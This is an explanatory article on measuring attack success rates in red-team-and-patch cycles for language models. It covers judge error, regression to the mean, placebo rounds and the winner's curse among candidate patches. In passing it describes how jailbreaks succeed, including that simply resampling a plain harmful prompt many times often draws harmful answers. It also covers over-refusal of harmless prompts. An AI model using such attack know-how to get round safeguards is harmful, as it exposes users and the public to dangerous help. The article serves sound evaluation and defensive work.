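# Stopping rules and regression to the mean in red-team-and-patch cycles for AI models

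## How a red-team-and-patch cycle works and how noisy its failure rate is

In AI development, red teaming means attacking one's own model to see where it misbehaves. For a language model, the attack is usually a prompt written to draw out an answer the model should refuse, such as help with a crime. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Developers usually then change the model or the software around it and attack again, repeating the cycle until failures look rare enough to release the model.

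Each pass through this loop is a round. People or other AI models write attack prompts and run them against the model. One run of one prompt against one version of the model is an attempt. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate, which serves as the model's failure rate. The developers study the successful attempts and build a patch, which is any change intended to stop attacks, such as further training, a new classifier, a filter, or a rewritten instruction. Then they attack the patched version, compute the rate again, and either release the model or start another round.

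So the decision at the end of a round depends on comparing two failure rates. Both come from small, noisy tests, and the second is measured after the developers have changed the model in response to the first.

### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes such a cycle for a family of small language models. Engineers assembled safety training data from public datasets and from material they made in response to red-team reports. They trained the model on it and ran a battery of benchmarks to pick release candidates. Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group independent of the people doing the safety training, then tested the candidates with direct requests, publicly known jailbreaks and longer conversations. The red team scored the answers with an automated tool and corrected the scores by hand. Its findings shaped the next batch of training data.

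After several rounds, Microsoft compared the models with and without this work on a set of prompts that the red team had used. Harmful answers fell by 75% on average, though Microsoft warned that the absolute percentages were inflated because the red team had crafted those prompts to elicit harm. The red team supplied both the findings that fed the training data and the prompts used in the comparison, so the 75% figure doesn't show how the models would do on attacks the red team never thought of. Before each handover, engineers also ran several candidates with different data mixes and shortlisted among them on measured scores, so luck may have contributed to the fall. At least some of the fall is probably real, but it is hard to say how much.

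The attack success rate also leaves out how often a model refuses harmless prompts, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. XSTest is a public set that mixes prompts a model should refuse with harmless ones that look similar. On it, Phi-3-small refused more of the bad prompts than Phi-3-medium (96.5% versus 79%), but also more of the harmless ones (26.4% versus 12.4%).

Microsoft used the same method for the next generation, Phi-4. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team tested the model for two weeks and found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further rounds of safety training.

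### What a falling rate can contain

Suppose a team runs 200 attack prompts once each and 40 succeed, giving a measured rate of 20%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a number like this as an estimate of the true rate, which is the probability that an attack drawn from the whole population of attacks that matter succeeds under stated conditions, as graded by a faultless assessor. Unless the team specifies which harmful goals count, what knowledge and resources the attacker has, and what counts as a success, the measured rate does not estimate any definite quantity.

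Now the team patches the model, runs the 200 prompts again and sees 24 successes, or 12%. The eight-point fall can contain four things.

- **A real gain.** The patched model refuses more attacks, including ones nobody has tried on it.
- **Regression to the mean.** Cases picked for an extreme measurement tend to score closer to average the next time. If the team re-tests only the 40 prompts that worked, some of them worked by luck and would fail on a second run with no patch at all.
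- **Selection.** If the team built five patches and kept the one with the lowest measured rate, that rate is probably low in part by chance.
- **A fit to known attacks.** The patch may have taught the model to recognise these particular prompts, in which case the rate drops on them and hardly anywhere else.

Ordinary sampling noise surrounds all four. It has no preferred direction, and it is the easiest part to put a number on.

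### Sizing the noise

If the attacks are independent draws, a failure rate p measured on n attacks has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a rate of 20% on 200 attacks, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, in this case from 14.5% to 25.5%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.

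That is a wide interval for a test that seems reasonably large, and many published tests are smaller. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give the example of 75 successes in 150, where the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They note that commonly used jailbreak datasets hold 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use only part of one, sometimes as few as 40.

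The simple interval breaks down at low rates, which is where a patching cycle hopes to end up. Two successes in 200 give 1% plus or minus 1.4 points, a range that includes negative rates. The Wilson interval, a variant that stays sensible near zero, gives 0.3% to 3.6%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use it for their jailbreak measurements for this reason. (A run with no successes at all needs its own treatment, because it proves less than it seems to.)

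A round compares two failure rates, and the difference between them includes the sampling error of both. If we treat the tests as separate samples, the fall from 20% to 12% has a standard error of √(0.0008 + 0.00053) = 0.036. The 95% interval for the improvement is then 0.9 to 15.1 percentage points, so the failure rate probably fell, but possibly by almost nothing.

Using the same attacks in both rounds gives a more precise estimate of the fall in the failure rate. Some prompts are hard for any version of the model and some are easy, and comparing results prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. Miller's formula for the variance of the fall adds the squares of the two standard errors, then subtracts twice the product of the standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of results. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the fall drops to 2.6 points and the interval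 narrows to between 2.9 and 13.1. This method only requires keeping the results for each prompt, but it does not correct for a patch that fits these particular prompts.

### Twenty templates are not two hundred attacks

All of this assumed 200 independent attacks, but the attacks in a red-team set are seldom independent. Someone finds a framing that works and writes ten versions of it with different topics or wordings, and the ten tend to succeed or fail together.

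If 200 attacks come from 20 templates with 10 variants each, and results within a template correlate at 0.5, Miller's correction for clustered data adds a term for every pair of attacks that share a template. There are 20 × 90 such pairs, counting each in both orders, and each contributes 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. Their sum divided by 200² is 0.0036. Adding the naive variance of 0.0008 gives 0.0044, whose square root is 0.066. The standard error is therefore 6.6 points, compared with 2.8 under the naive formula.

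A quicker way to get the same result is to divide the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation within a template. Here that is 200 / 5.5, so the 200 attempts provide as much information as about 36 independent ones. The interval around 20% now runs from 7% to 33%. To narrow it, the team needs new templates, because writing more variants barely helps. With 100 variants per template, 2,000 attempts are worth about 40 independent ones.

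The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a team should estimate the correlation from its own data. The effect also appears in real tests. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the clustered one was about three times the naive one. Teams that prefer simulation to formulas can resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one group and resamples questions, because the paraphrases are not independent.

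### Randomness in the attack, the answer and the judge

The failure rate will probably change if you repeat the same test on the same model. Many automated attack methods produce different prompts from each random start. The model samples its answers, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on another. A language model acting as judge may also sample its verdicts, so its rating of the same answer can change between runs from harmful to harmless.

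Monteuuis and colleagues varied these sources one at a time, using four attack methods, five open-weight target models and two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. Changing the random start of the attack moved the rate by up to 20 points in most set-ups and by 50 in one. Part of that spread arose because the test set had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. Changing the target model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, moved the rate by up to 18 points in no consistent direction.

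The judge mattered more. When the researchers required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the measured rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The requirement made no difference when the judge's temperature was zero, so the whole drop came from random variation in the judge's verdicts on borderline answers. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's rate was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at zero. The targets were open models with fairly light safety training, and the size of these effects may differ for commercial systems. Few papers report the judge's temperature, though anyone can hold it constant.

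A model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. The same researchers sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical output 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

Miller advises against setting the tested model's temperature to zero as well to reduce noise, unless the model will run that way in use. An attack that works in three attempts out of ten at normal settings may never work at zero, and the test would then miss the weakness. Beyer and colleagues make the same criticism of jailbreak research, where zero-temperature testing is the norm and makes models look more robust than they are.

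Repeating each attack several times and averaging the results is the better way to reduce the noise. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs could remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test, and only adding questions reduces it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on a coding test of 164 problems, averaging answers over repeated runs cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

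### When the judge is wrong

Averaging removes random errors from a judge. It leaves errors that lean one way.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers. If the true attack success rate is 10%, the measured rate will on average be 0.9 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 11.7%. If a patch then stops every attack, the measured rate will on average be 3%. The complete fix appears as a 74% reduction, and a team aiming for a measured rate below 2% would keep patching a model that no longer fails. As the true rate falls, false alarms make up a larger share of flagged answers, reaching about three in four at a true rate of 1%.

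*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for estimating the true failure rate from the measured one. In this setting, it amounts to subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the numbers above, this gives (11.7% − 3%) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 10%. But both judge rates are estimates from answers that people have graded by hand. If someone checks 100 harmless answers and finds three wrong flags, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%. That range is narrow enough to identify a broken judge but far too wide to correct a measured rate of 4%.

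A worse problem for a patching cycle is that the correction assumes the judge makes the same errors before and after the patch, but a patch changes the answers the judge reads. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's mistakes split differently between false positives and false negatives on the two systems, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge therefore needs the same balance of these mistakes on both systems, as well as the same accuracy.

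This happens in practice. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that models trained with a defence known as circuit breakers drew more false alarms from the judge than undefended models did, which would make a working patch look worse than it is. They also reworked results that OpenAI researchers had published for its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. With the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of them and Claude 78.9%, a difference that chance would produce about four times in a thousand. Human graders put the figures at 92% and 90%, which is no detectable difference. The automated judge had understated Claude's resistance by 11 points and o1's by less than 5. (Beyer and colleagues read the automated scores off a chart, so the counts are approximate.)

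For judge calibration, a patched model counts as a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against reusing one model's judge calibration for another by default, and recommends estimating, with an interval, how much the judge's quality differs between the two. Beyer and colleagues suggest hand-checking around 100 answers for each new attack or defence. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues looked at judges under shifts in the attack, the model and the data. Monteuuis and colleagues summarise the judges' performance in that study as only slightly better, on average, than a coin toss.

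Even switching between reputable judge models changes the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Adding test items does not reduce the variance from differences between judges. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording.

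If the same judge grades both rounds and errs in the same way on both, its general severity mostly cancels out when a team compares the two failure rates. The severity still affects each absolute rate, so it matters when the team checks a rate against a release threshold.

### How many tries the attacker gets

The discussion so far assumes one attempt per attack, but many evaluations allow k attempts and count a success if any of them works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k.

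| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

A patch that cuts an attack's chance of success per attempt from 5% to 1% is a fivefold improvement against someone who tries once, but it achieves almost nothing against someone who tries 392 times. A report therefore has to give k, the number of attempts.

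The 3% row also shows what a perfectly safe model would score with the judge described earlier, 26% with ten attempts and 78% with fifty, if the judge's false alarms were independent across attempts. Beyer and colleagues therefore want evaluations with many attempts to account for these false alarms, and people to check the supposed successes wherever possible.

An average rate per attempt does not determine the rate for k attempts either. If 20 of 100 prompts always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% at one attempt and still 20% at ten. If each of the 100 prompts works one time in five, the rate is 20% at one attempt but 89% at ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% in almost all settings, but the rate for at least one success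 in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random, because many prompts went from a practically zero chance of success to a small one.

Repeating a plain prompt is therefore a serious attack, and a sophisticated attack should have to outperform it. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreak methods and asked Llama 2 7B each one 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods in the earlier study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and many of the others had scored much lower, mostly below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

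In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers tested this defence with an iterative attacker, a language model that had up to ten turns and was told after each one whether it had evaded the monitor and whether the target had given a harmful answer. They ran the attacker on 100 harmful queries, 20 times each.

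For every query, they counted how many of the 20 first turns succeeded and used the formula above to estimate the success rate of T independent repeats of that first turn. Summed over the queries, repetition beat the iterative attacker at every budget above one turn. They then optimised the attacker's instructions, which raised its single-turn success from 20% to 26%, but repetition still did better. A version that also saw successes and failures from other runs beat repetition by a negligible margin. If anything, the method understated repetition's success, because the formula tends to give too low an answer when the chance is estimated from 20 runs. The result covers one design of attacker and is little guide to how people would do if they studied a defence and built an attack around it. It does show that a success rate that rises with the number of turns is not evidence that the attacker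 is learning.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing two measured rates. The true rates behind them must be comparable quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must be a valid measurement of its own true rate. In their medical example, nobody would accept a new treatment because its two-year survival rate beats the old treatment's three-year survival rate, however many patients took part.

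Published jailbreak research includes comparisons of that kind. One well-known paper reported 89% success for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG, an established automated attack. For the 89% figure, a prompt counted as broken if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31% came from a single answer per prompt. By the formula above, a prompt with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer per attempt would almost certainly count as broken under the first rule and almost never under the second. A company can easily make the same mistake, for instance by giving its red team a week for the first round and an afternoon for the second.

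The prompts themselves can make a measurement invalid. In the earlier comparison of 17 methods, the "harmful" prompts succeeded without a jailbreak between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many, such as requests for tips on using adult dating apps, asked for nothing forbidden. Of ten prompts in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of the policy it was supposed to test, seven borderline and two not violations. A patching cycle that uses such prompts will record progress whenever the model learns to refuse reasonable questions.

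Easily overlooked technical details also change the measured failure rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts with small, reasonable changes to the set-up. They varied which published template formatted the conversation, how the code filtered unusable characters, and whether the model ran at reduced numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, lowered it to 47%. The model received no safety training between these runs. A team that updates its test software between two rounds could therefore see a fall larger than the eight points in the example above without any patch. Running the old model again on the new set-up would show whether the software caused the fall.

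## Re-testing the attacks that worked

In 1885 the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of parents with those of their adult children. Very tall parents tended to have tall children, but the children were on average less tall than the parents, and the children of very short parents were also closer to the average. Galton called this "regression towards mediocrity". Extreme height usually takes a lucky combination of causes, and parents pass on only some of them, so the pattern doesn't require any force pulling children towards the average. Very tall children also have parents who are on average less tall than they are, even though a child's height can't affect a parent's.

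The same thing happens whenever somebody picks cases because they measured as extreme and then measures them again. People see a doctor when their back hurts most, and many would feel better a week later without treatment, but people credit the treatment.

When a red team lists only the prompts that worked, the listed attacks have a measured success rate of 100%. Some would work almost every time if repeated, while others work one time in twenty and happened to work this time.

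### How far the rate falls without a patch

Let p be an attack's chance of succeeding in one attempt against the unpatched model. An attack gets onto the list with probability p. If attempts are independent, it gets onto the list and then works again with probability p². When a team tries many attacks once each, the share that reaches the list is therefore the mean of p, and the share that reaches it and works again is the mean of p². The success rate to expect from re-running the list on an unchanged model is the ratio of the two:

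mean of p² / mean of p = mean of p + (variance of p / mean of p)

The right-hand side follows because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. If all attacks have the same chance of success, the variance is zero and the listed attacks do no better than average on the re-test. The more these chances differ, the more the list consists of attacks that really are strong, and the less its success rate falls.

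Suppose each attack's chance of working follows a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, in which most attacks almost never work and a few work often. The mean is 0.5 / 5 = 10% and the variance is 0.015, so the expected re-test rate is 0.1 + 0.015 / 0.1 = 25%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 work and go on the list. When the team runs those 100 again, about 25 work, so the measured rate falls from 100% to 25% even though the model hasn't changed. If the team had re-run all 1,000, about 75 of the 900 attacks that failed the first time would have worked, and the total would still be about 100.

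Now suppose a patch halves every attack's chance of success. The listed attacks then succeed 12.5% of the time, so the team reports an 87.5% fall in the success rate, although the patch reduced it by 50%.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If the red team tries each prompt ten times and lists every prompt that worked at least once, about 45% of the prompts are listed, and their expected success rate on a new attempt is only 18%.

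Real sets of attacks vary widely in this respect. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted Beta distributions to the success chances of 159 harmful requests under twelve combinations of attack method, target model and judge. Each attempt in their data is a fresh run of the whole attack on the same request, so the formula gives the chance that a request that produced a harmful answer once will do so again. The fits imply re-test rates of about 9% to 78%. One combination, with parameters 0.64 and 5.55, is close to the example above and implies 23%.

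The Beta distribution fitted that combination and one other poorly, and its fit to a third was borderline. Feng and colleagues link the poor fits partly to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always succeed. The formula with the mean and variance doesn't assume a Beta distribution, but extra requests at both extremes raise the variance, so the true re-test rate could be higher than the fit implies.

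### When the fall is small

If the model and judge always give the same result for the same prompt, every p is 0 or 1, so the formula gives 100% and the success rate doesn't fall on re-testing. The rate also falls little when nearly every attack works, because the list then includes nearly every attack tried.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran an automated attack on Vicuna 7B, an open model with weak safety training, for 100 harmful requests, and repeated the whole search with three random starts. About 74% of attempts succeeded, and the average correlation between the results of two runs was 0.62. For a mean success rate m and a correlation φ between runs, the formula above becomes m + φ(1 − m), which gives a re-test rate of about 90%. At a mean success rate of 10%, the same correlation would give 66%.

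Repeating an attack gives exactly the same result less often than one might expect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes randomness as usually negligible on locally run models, but reports differences of 1 to 3% in the attack success rate when the researchers queried some models through an outside provider. Those are differences in the overall rate, which can stay the same even when different attacks succeed, as with the 1,000 attacks above.

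Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 plainly harmful requests on four open models, with four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer). With the temperature fixed at zero, the share was still 5 to 12%, some of it due to the judge. Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable. Those requests are the most likely to get onto a red team's list, so an average over all prompts understates how unstable the list is.

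### How often successful jailbreaks work again

Few published studies re-run successful jailbreaks on the same unchanged model and report how often they work again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) has the clearest measurement, from re-running successful prompts 100 times each. At temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful answers on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The text average ranged from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing, and the averages were only slightly higher, from 15% to 52%.

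These prompts came from very long searches, with up to 10,000 variants of each text request, so the formula would predict strong regression. A human red team that writes a dozen careful prompts would probably see less. The models also date from 2024. Still, if a team had applied an empty patch to Gemini Pro and re-run these text attacks, the attacks' success rate would have fallen by 85%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition that produced enough data for a much bigger measurement of repeat success. Participants attacked AI agents built on 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded about 62,000 times. The organisers then re-ran successful attacks on the models where they had first worked and on other models. They report that attacks succeeded most often on their original models, but they use the comparison to study how attacks transfer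 between models and do not discuss repeat success as a baseline.

The result of a re-test also depends on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. With one attempt per request, none succeeded. When they sampled 100 answers per request, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language model that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is counted 25. Whether the other 25 went on a list of weaknesses would depend only on the choice of judge.

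If a judge's false alarms are random, they regress too. Suppose the true success rate is 10% and the judge is the one from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers. About 23% of the list would then be false alarms, and nearly all of those would disappear on the re-test. If the judge instead made the same mistake on the same kind of answer every time, the false alarms would stay on the list.

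### Running the unpatched model again

The most direct remedy is to run the listed attacks again on both the unpatched and the patched model, with the same judge, settings and software. The team then compares the two new rates, using the unpatched model's new rate as the baseline instead of the original 100%. In the example, the attacks succeed 25% of the time on the unpatched model and 12.5% of the time on the patched one, which correctly shows that the patch halved their success rate.

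Testing both versions takes extra attempts, and the team has to keep the old one working. With 100 listed attacks and one attempt per attack on each model, the 95% interval for the 12.5-point fall runs from about 2 to 23 points. With ten attempts per attack on each model, or 2,000 runs in total, the interval narrows to between 9 and 16 points. That many runs is easy to do with an automated attack on a text model, but it is a lot of work if a person has to conduct each conversation.

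Outsiders often can't re-test attacks on the earlier version of a model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that the success rate of one set of published attacks on OpenAI's GPT models dropped to about 5% after its release, "likely due to safety patches". That explanation is plausible, but an outside tester can check it only while the provider still serves the earlier version.

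A baseline of this kind can change a conclusion. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. Excluding one strong classifier, the results for pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than the noise. Without the no-safeguard baseline, the correlations between safeguards would have looked like evidence of a shared weakness.

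Re-running the successful attacks on the unpatched model gives a baseline free of the luck that put them on the list, but it can't show how the patch handles attacks the developers have never seen. That requires testing both versions on new attacks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions. They found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused test items removed the overstatement of the gain on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

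### Requiring several successes

A team can also demand more than one success before it lists an attack. In the same example, with 1,000 attacks to start with, stricter rules have these effects:

| Successes required | Attacks listed | Expected success rate on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 100 | 25% |
| 2 out of 2 | 25 | 36% |
| 3 out of 3 | 9 | 44% |
| 5 out of 5 | 2 | 55% |

Requiring an attack to work three times out of three takes only 1,125 attempts instead of 1,000, because the team drops an attack as soon as it fails. But the rule doesn't remove regression to the mean. Attacks that pass it work less than half the time afterwards, so the team still has to measure their success rates on new attempts and leave out the attempts that got them listed.

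The larger problem with the three-success rule is that it excludes attacks that work only some of the time. An attack that works one time in five has less than a 1% chance of passing, but someone who tries it ten times will usually succeed at least once. The rule is useful for choosing which attacks to study first, but failing it is a poor reason to ignore an attack.

### Placebo rounds and phantom gains

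In a placebo round, the team runs the whole cycle with a patch that changes nothing. It attacks the model, lists the successful attacks, relabels the same model as a new version and measures again, preferably without telling the red team. Any improvement is an artefact of the procedure. Unlike a re-run baseline, a placebo round also captures changes in the attackers, such as a red team that has used up its best ideas by the second week. It takes as much work as a real round, except for building the patch.

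The most thorough test of this idea comes from outside red teaming. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B for three rounds on mathematics problems and ran a copy without this training through the same evaluation. They counted the problems each model appeared to gain or lose.

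The frozen copy appeared to change between two evaluations that took one answer per problem at temperature zero. Of 200 problems, it failed nine that it had solved the first time and solved six that it had failed. When the researchers instead measured the success rate over 128 samples per problem, one apparent loss and no gains remained. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time instead of 64 together cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

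One of their measures involves selecting cases much as a red team does, but in the other direction. Researchers in this field take the problems a model failed in every attempt before training and count how many it solves at least once afterwards. The frozen copy "gained" 7 of 25 such problems (28%), each through a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers removed the false gains in that comparison. But Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, and across the 110 possible pairings the false-gain rate under the stricter rule was 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% that one of the self-training methods had scored.

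A single placebo round is not enough to estimate the false-gain rate. Even with four evaluations of the unchanged model, the estimate could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the researchers used. It took nine evaluations to get reliably within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven. Xu and colleagues had eleven because every experiment started by testing the untrained model. A patching team can collect repeat evaluations in the same way by re-running the original model in each round.

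They also compared their measurement with a calculated false-gain rate of 4.4%, which was too low to expose the false result. The calculation treated a problem with no successes in 1,408 attempts as having zero chance of success. The re-test formula has the same weakness if a team uses rough estimates of p, so a measured baseline is safer than a calculated one.

In one part of the study, Xu and colleagues tested safety directly by giving the model 50 harmful requests, four times each, before and after self-training. They ran this test three times on the same saved versions, and the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The middle result was statistically significant, so a team that had run only that test could have reported that training had made the model less safe. If the two versions had been in the opposite order, the same chance result would have looked like a successful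 patch.

The study's design carries over to patching almost unchanged, but its percentages do not, because it used one family of models and short training runs, mostly on mathematics, and its refusal test counted refusals by looking for set phrases. Some effects remained after controls. Training on answers from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while the frozen copy showed no improvement on the same test. A patch with a large effect should stand out from its placebo rounds in the same way.

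### Shrinking the estimates

The last remedy needs no new attempts if the team has recorded its failures as well as its successes. It pulls each attack's measured success rate towards the average for the whole set, most strongly for attacks with few attempts. If success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the standard result, given by Feng and colleagues, estimates an attack's chance of success as (α + k) / (α + β + n) after k successes in n attempts.

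In the running example, an attack that worked in its only attempt has an estimated success rate of 1.5 / 6 = 25%. An attack that worked in six of ten attempts has an estimated rate of 6.5 / 15 = 43%, so it is probably the stronger of the two, even though its raw success rate is 60% and the other's is 100%. An attack that failed in all ten attempts has an estimated rate of 3% rather than zero.

Hu and Tang tested a related correction on rewritten instructions that had won a comparison on 16 test items. On average, the winners' raw advantage differed from their advantage on held-out items by 5 points, and the advantage as shrunk by the correction differed by at most 0.6 points.

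This method depends on the fitted distribution. The team needs results for every attack it tried, because fitting only the successes would make the estimated success rates far too high. It also needs repeated attempts to separate luck from real differences. In a simulation limited to 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate of α from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. A patch changes the distribution, so the team must fit it again for the patched model. Where the Beta distribution fits badly, as it did for some of the attacks Feng and colleagues tested, individual estimates can be wrong even if the average is right.

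### One success is enough to justify a patch

A security engineer might object that if the model has once given usable help with a serious crime, the weakness exists, and nobody should wait for the attack to work again before fixing it.

One confirmed success is a good reason to build a patch, especially where a single answer could do great harm. An attacker can repeat an attack as easily as a tester can, and in the example, 82 of the 100 listed attacks would work at least once in ten more tries.

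But the list's 100% success rate can't serve as a baseline for measuring the patch's effect, because only attacks that had succeeded were listed. Any later measurement will almost certainly be lower, even if the patch did nothing. Using the 100% as a baseline does the most damage when a team judges each attack separately, re-running it once after the patch and closing the case if the attack fails. With no patch, 75 of the 100 listed attacks would fail that single re-test, and 18 would fail ten re-tests in a row.

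## Choosing among candidate patches

Developers usually try several versions of a patch, varying the mix of training data, the threshold for a filter or the wording of an instruction. They measure the attack success rate of each version and keep the one with the lowest rate. That version is probably better than most of the others, but luck probably also lowered its measured rate, and the luck won't repeat on new attacks. Statisticians call this tendency to overstate the winner's performance the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

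### The size of the overstatement

Suppose a team is choosing among 16 equally good patches, and attacks succeed against each one 20% of the time. If the team measures every patch on its own sample of 200 attacks, the errors are independent and each measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 points. The lowest of the 16 measured rates will on average be 1.77 standard errors, or 5 points, below the true rate. The selected patch will therefore appear to have an attack success rate of about 15%, although a patch picked at random would be just as good.

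The number 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Other numbers of candidates give these values:

| Equally good patches | Expected overstatement in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.0 |

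The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, so building fewer patches does little to reduce it. Testing with four times as many attacks halves the overstatement.

At the low attack success rates that teams aim to reach by the end of a patching cycle, luck can hide most of the remaining failures. If 16 patches each have a true rate of 2% and the team tests each on a separate set of 200 attacks, the best patch will show one successful attack on average, or 0.5%. The chance that at least one patch shows no successful attacks is one in four.

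Real patches differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang, who studied models that rewrite their own instructions, give a formula for how much. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates and e is the standard error of each measurement, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is √(s² + e²) times the number in the table's middle column. A share s² / (s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With 16 patches and both s and e at 2.8 points, the winner appears 7.0 points better than the average patch but is really 3.5 points better. Picking the winner is therefore the right decision, but reporting its winning score is a mistake because that score overstates the improvement.

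### When every patch faces the same attacks

Most teams run all their candidates on the same attacks, which reduces the overstatement. If the 200 attacks happen to be easy to resist, every patch scores well and the ranking stays the same. Only noise that affects the patches differently can change which one ranks first.

A team can estimate that noise from its own records. If the results of two equally good patches differ on a share d of n attacks, the noise specific to each patch has a standard error of about √(d / 2n). When the results differ on 16% of 200 attacks, this is √(0.16 / 400) = 2.0 points. The best of 16 such patches beats the average by 3.5 points through luck alone, compared with 5 points when the errors are independent. The shared noise can still make the whole group's rates too low or too high, but it doesn't add to the winner's lead.

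Similar candidates leave even less room for luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts for classifying text behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model varied the least. A correction that treated all the candidates as independent overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction. Similarity also limits what a team can gain by choosing, so a hundred patches that a model generates from one request may offer little more choice than three different ideas.

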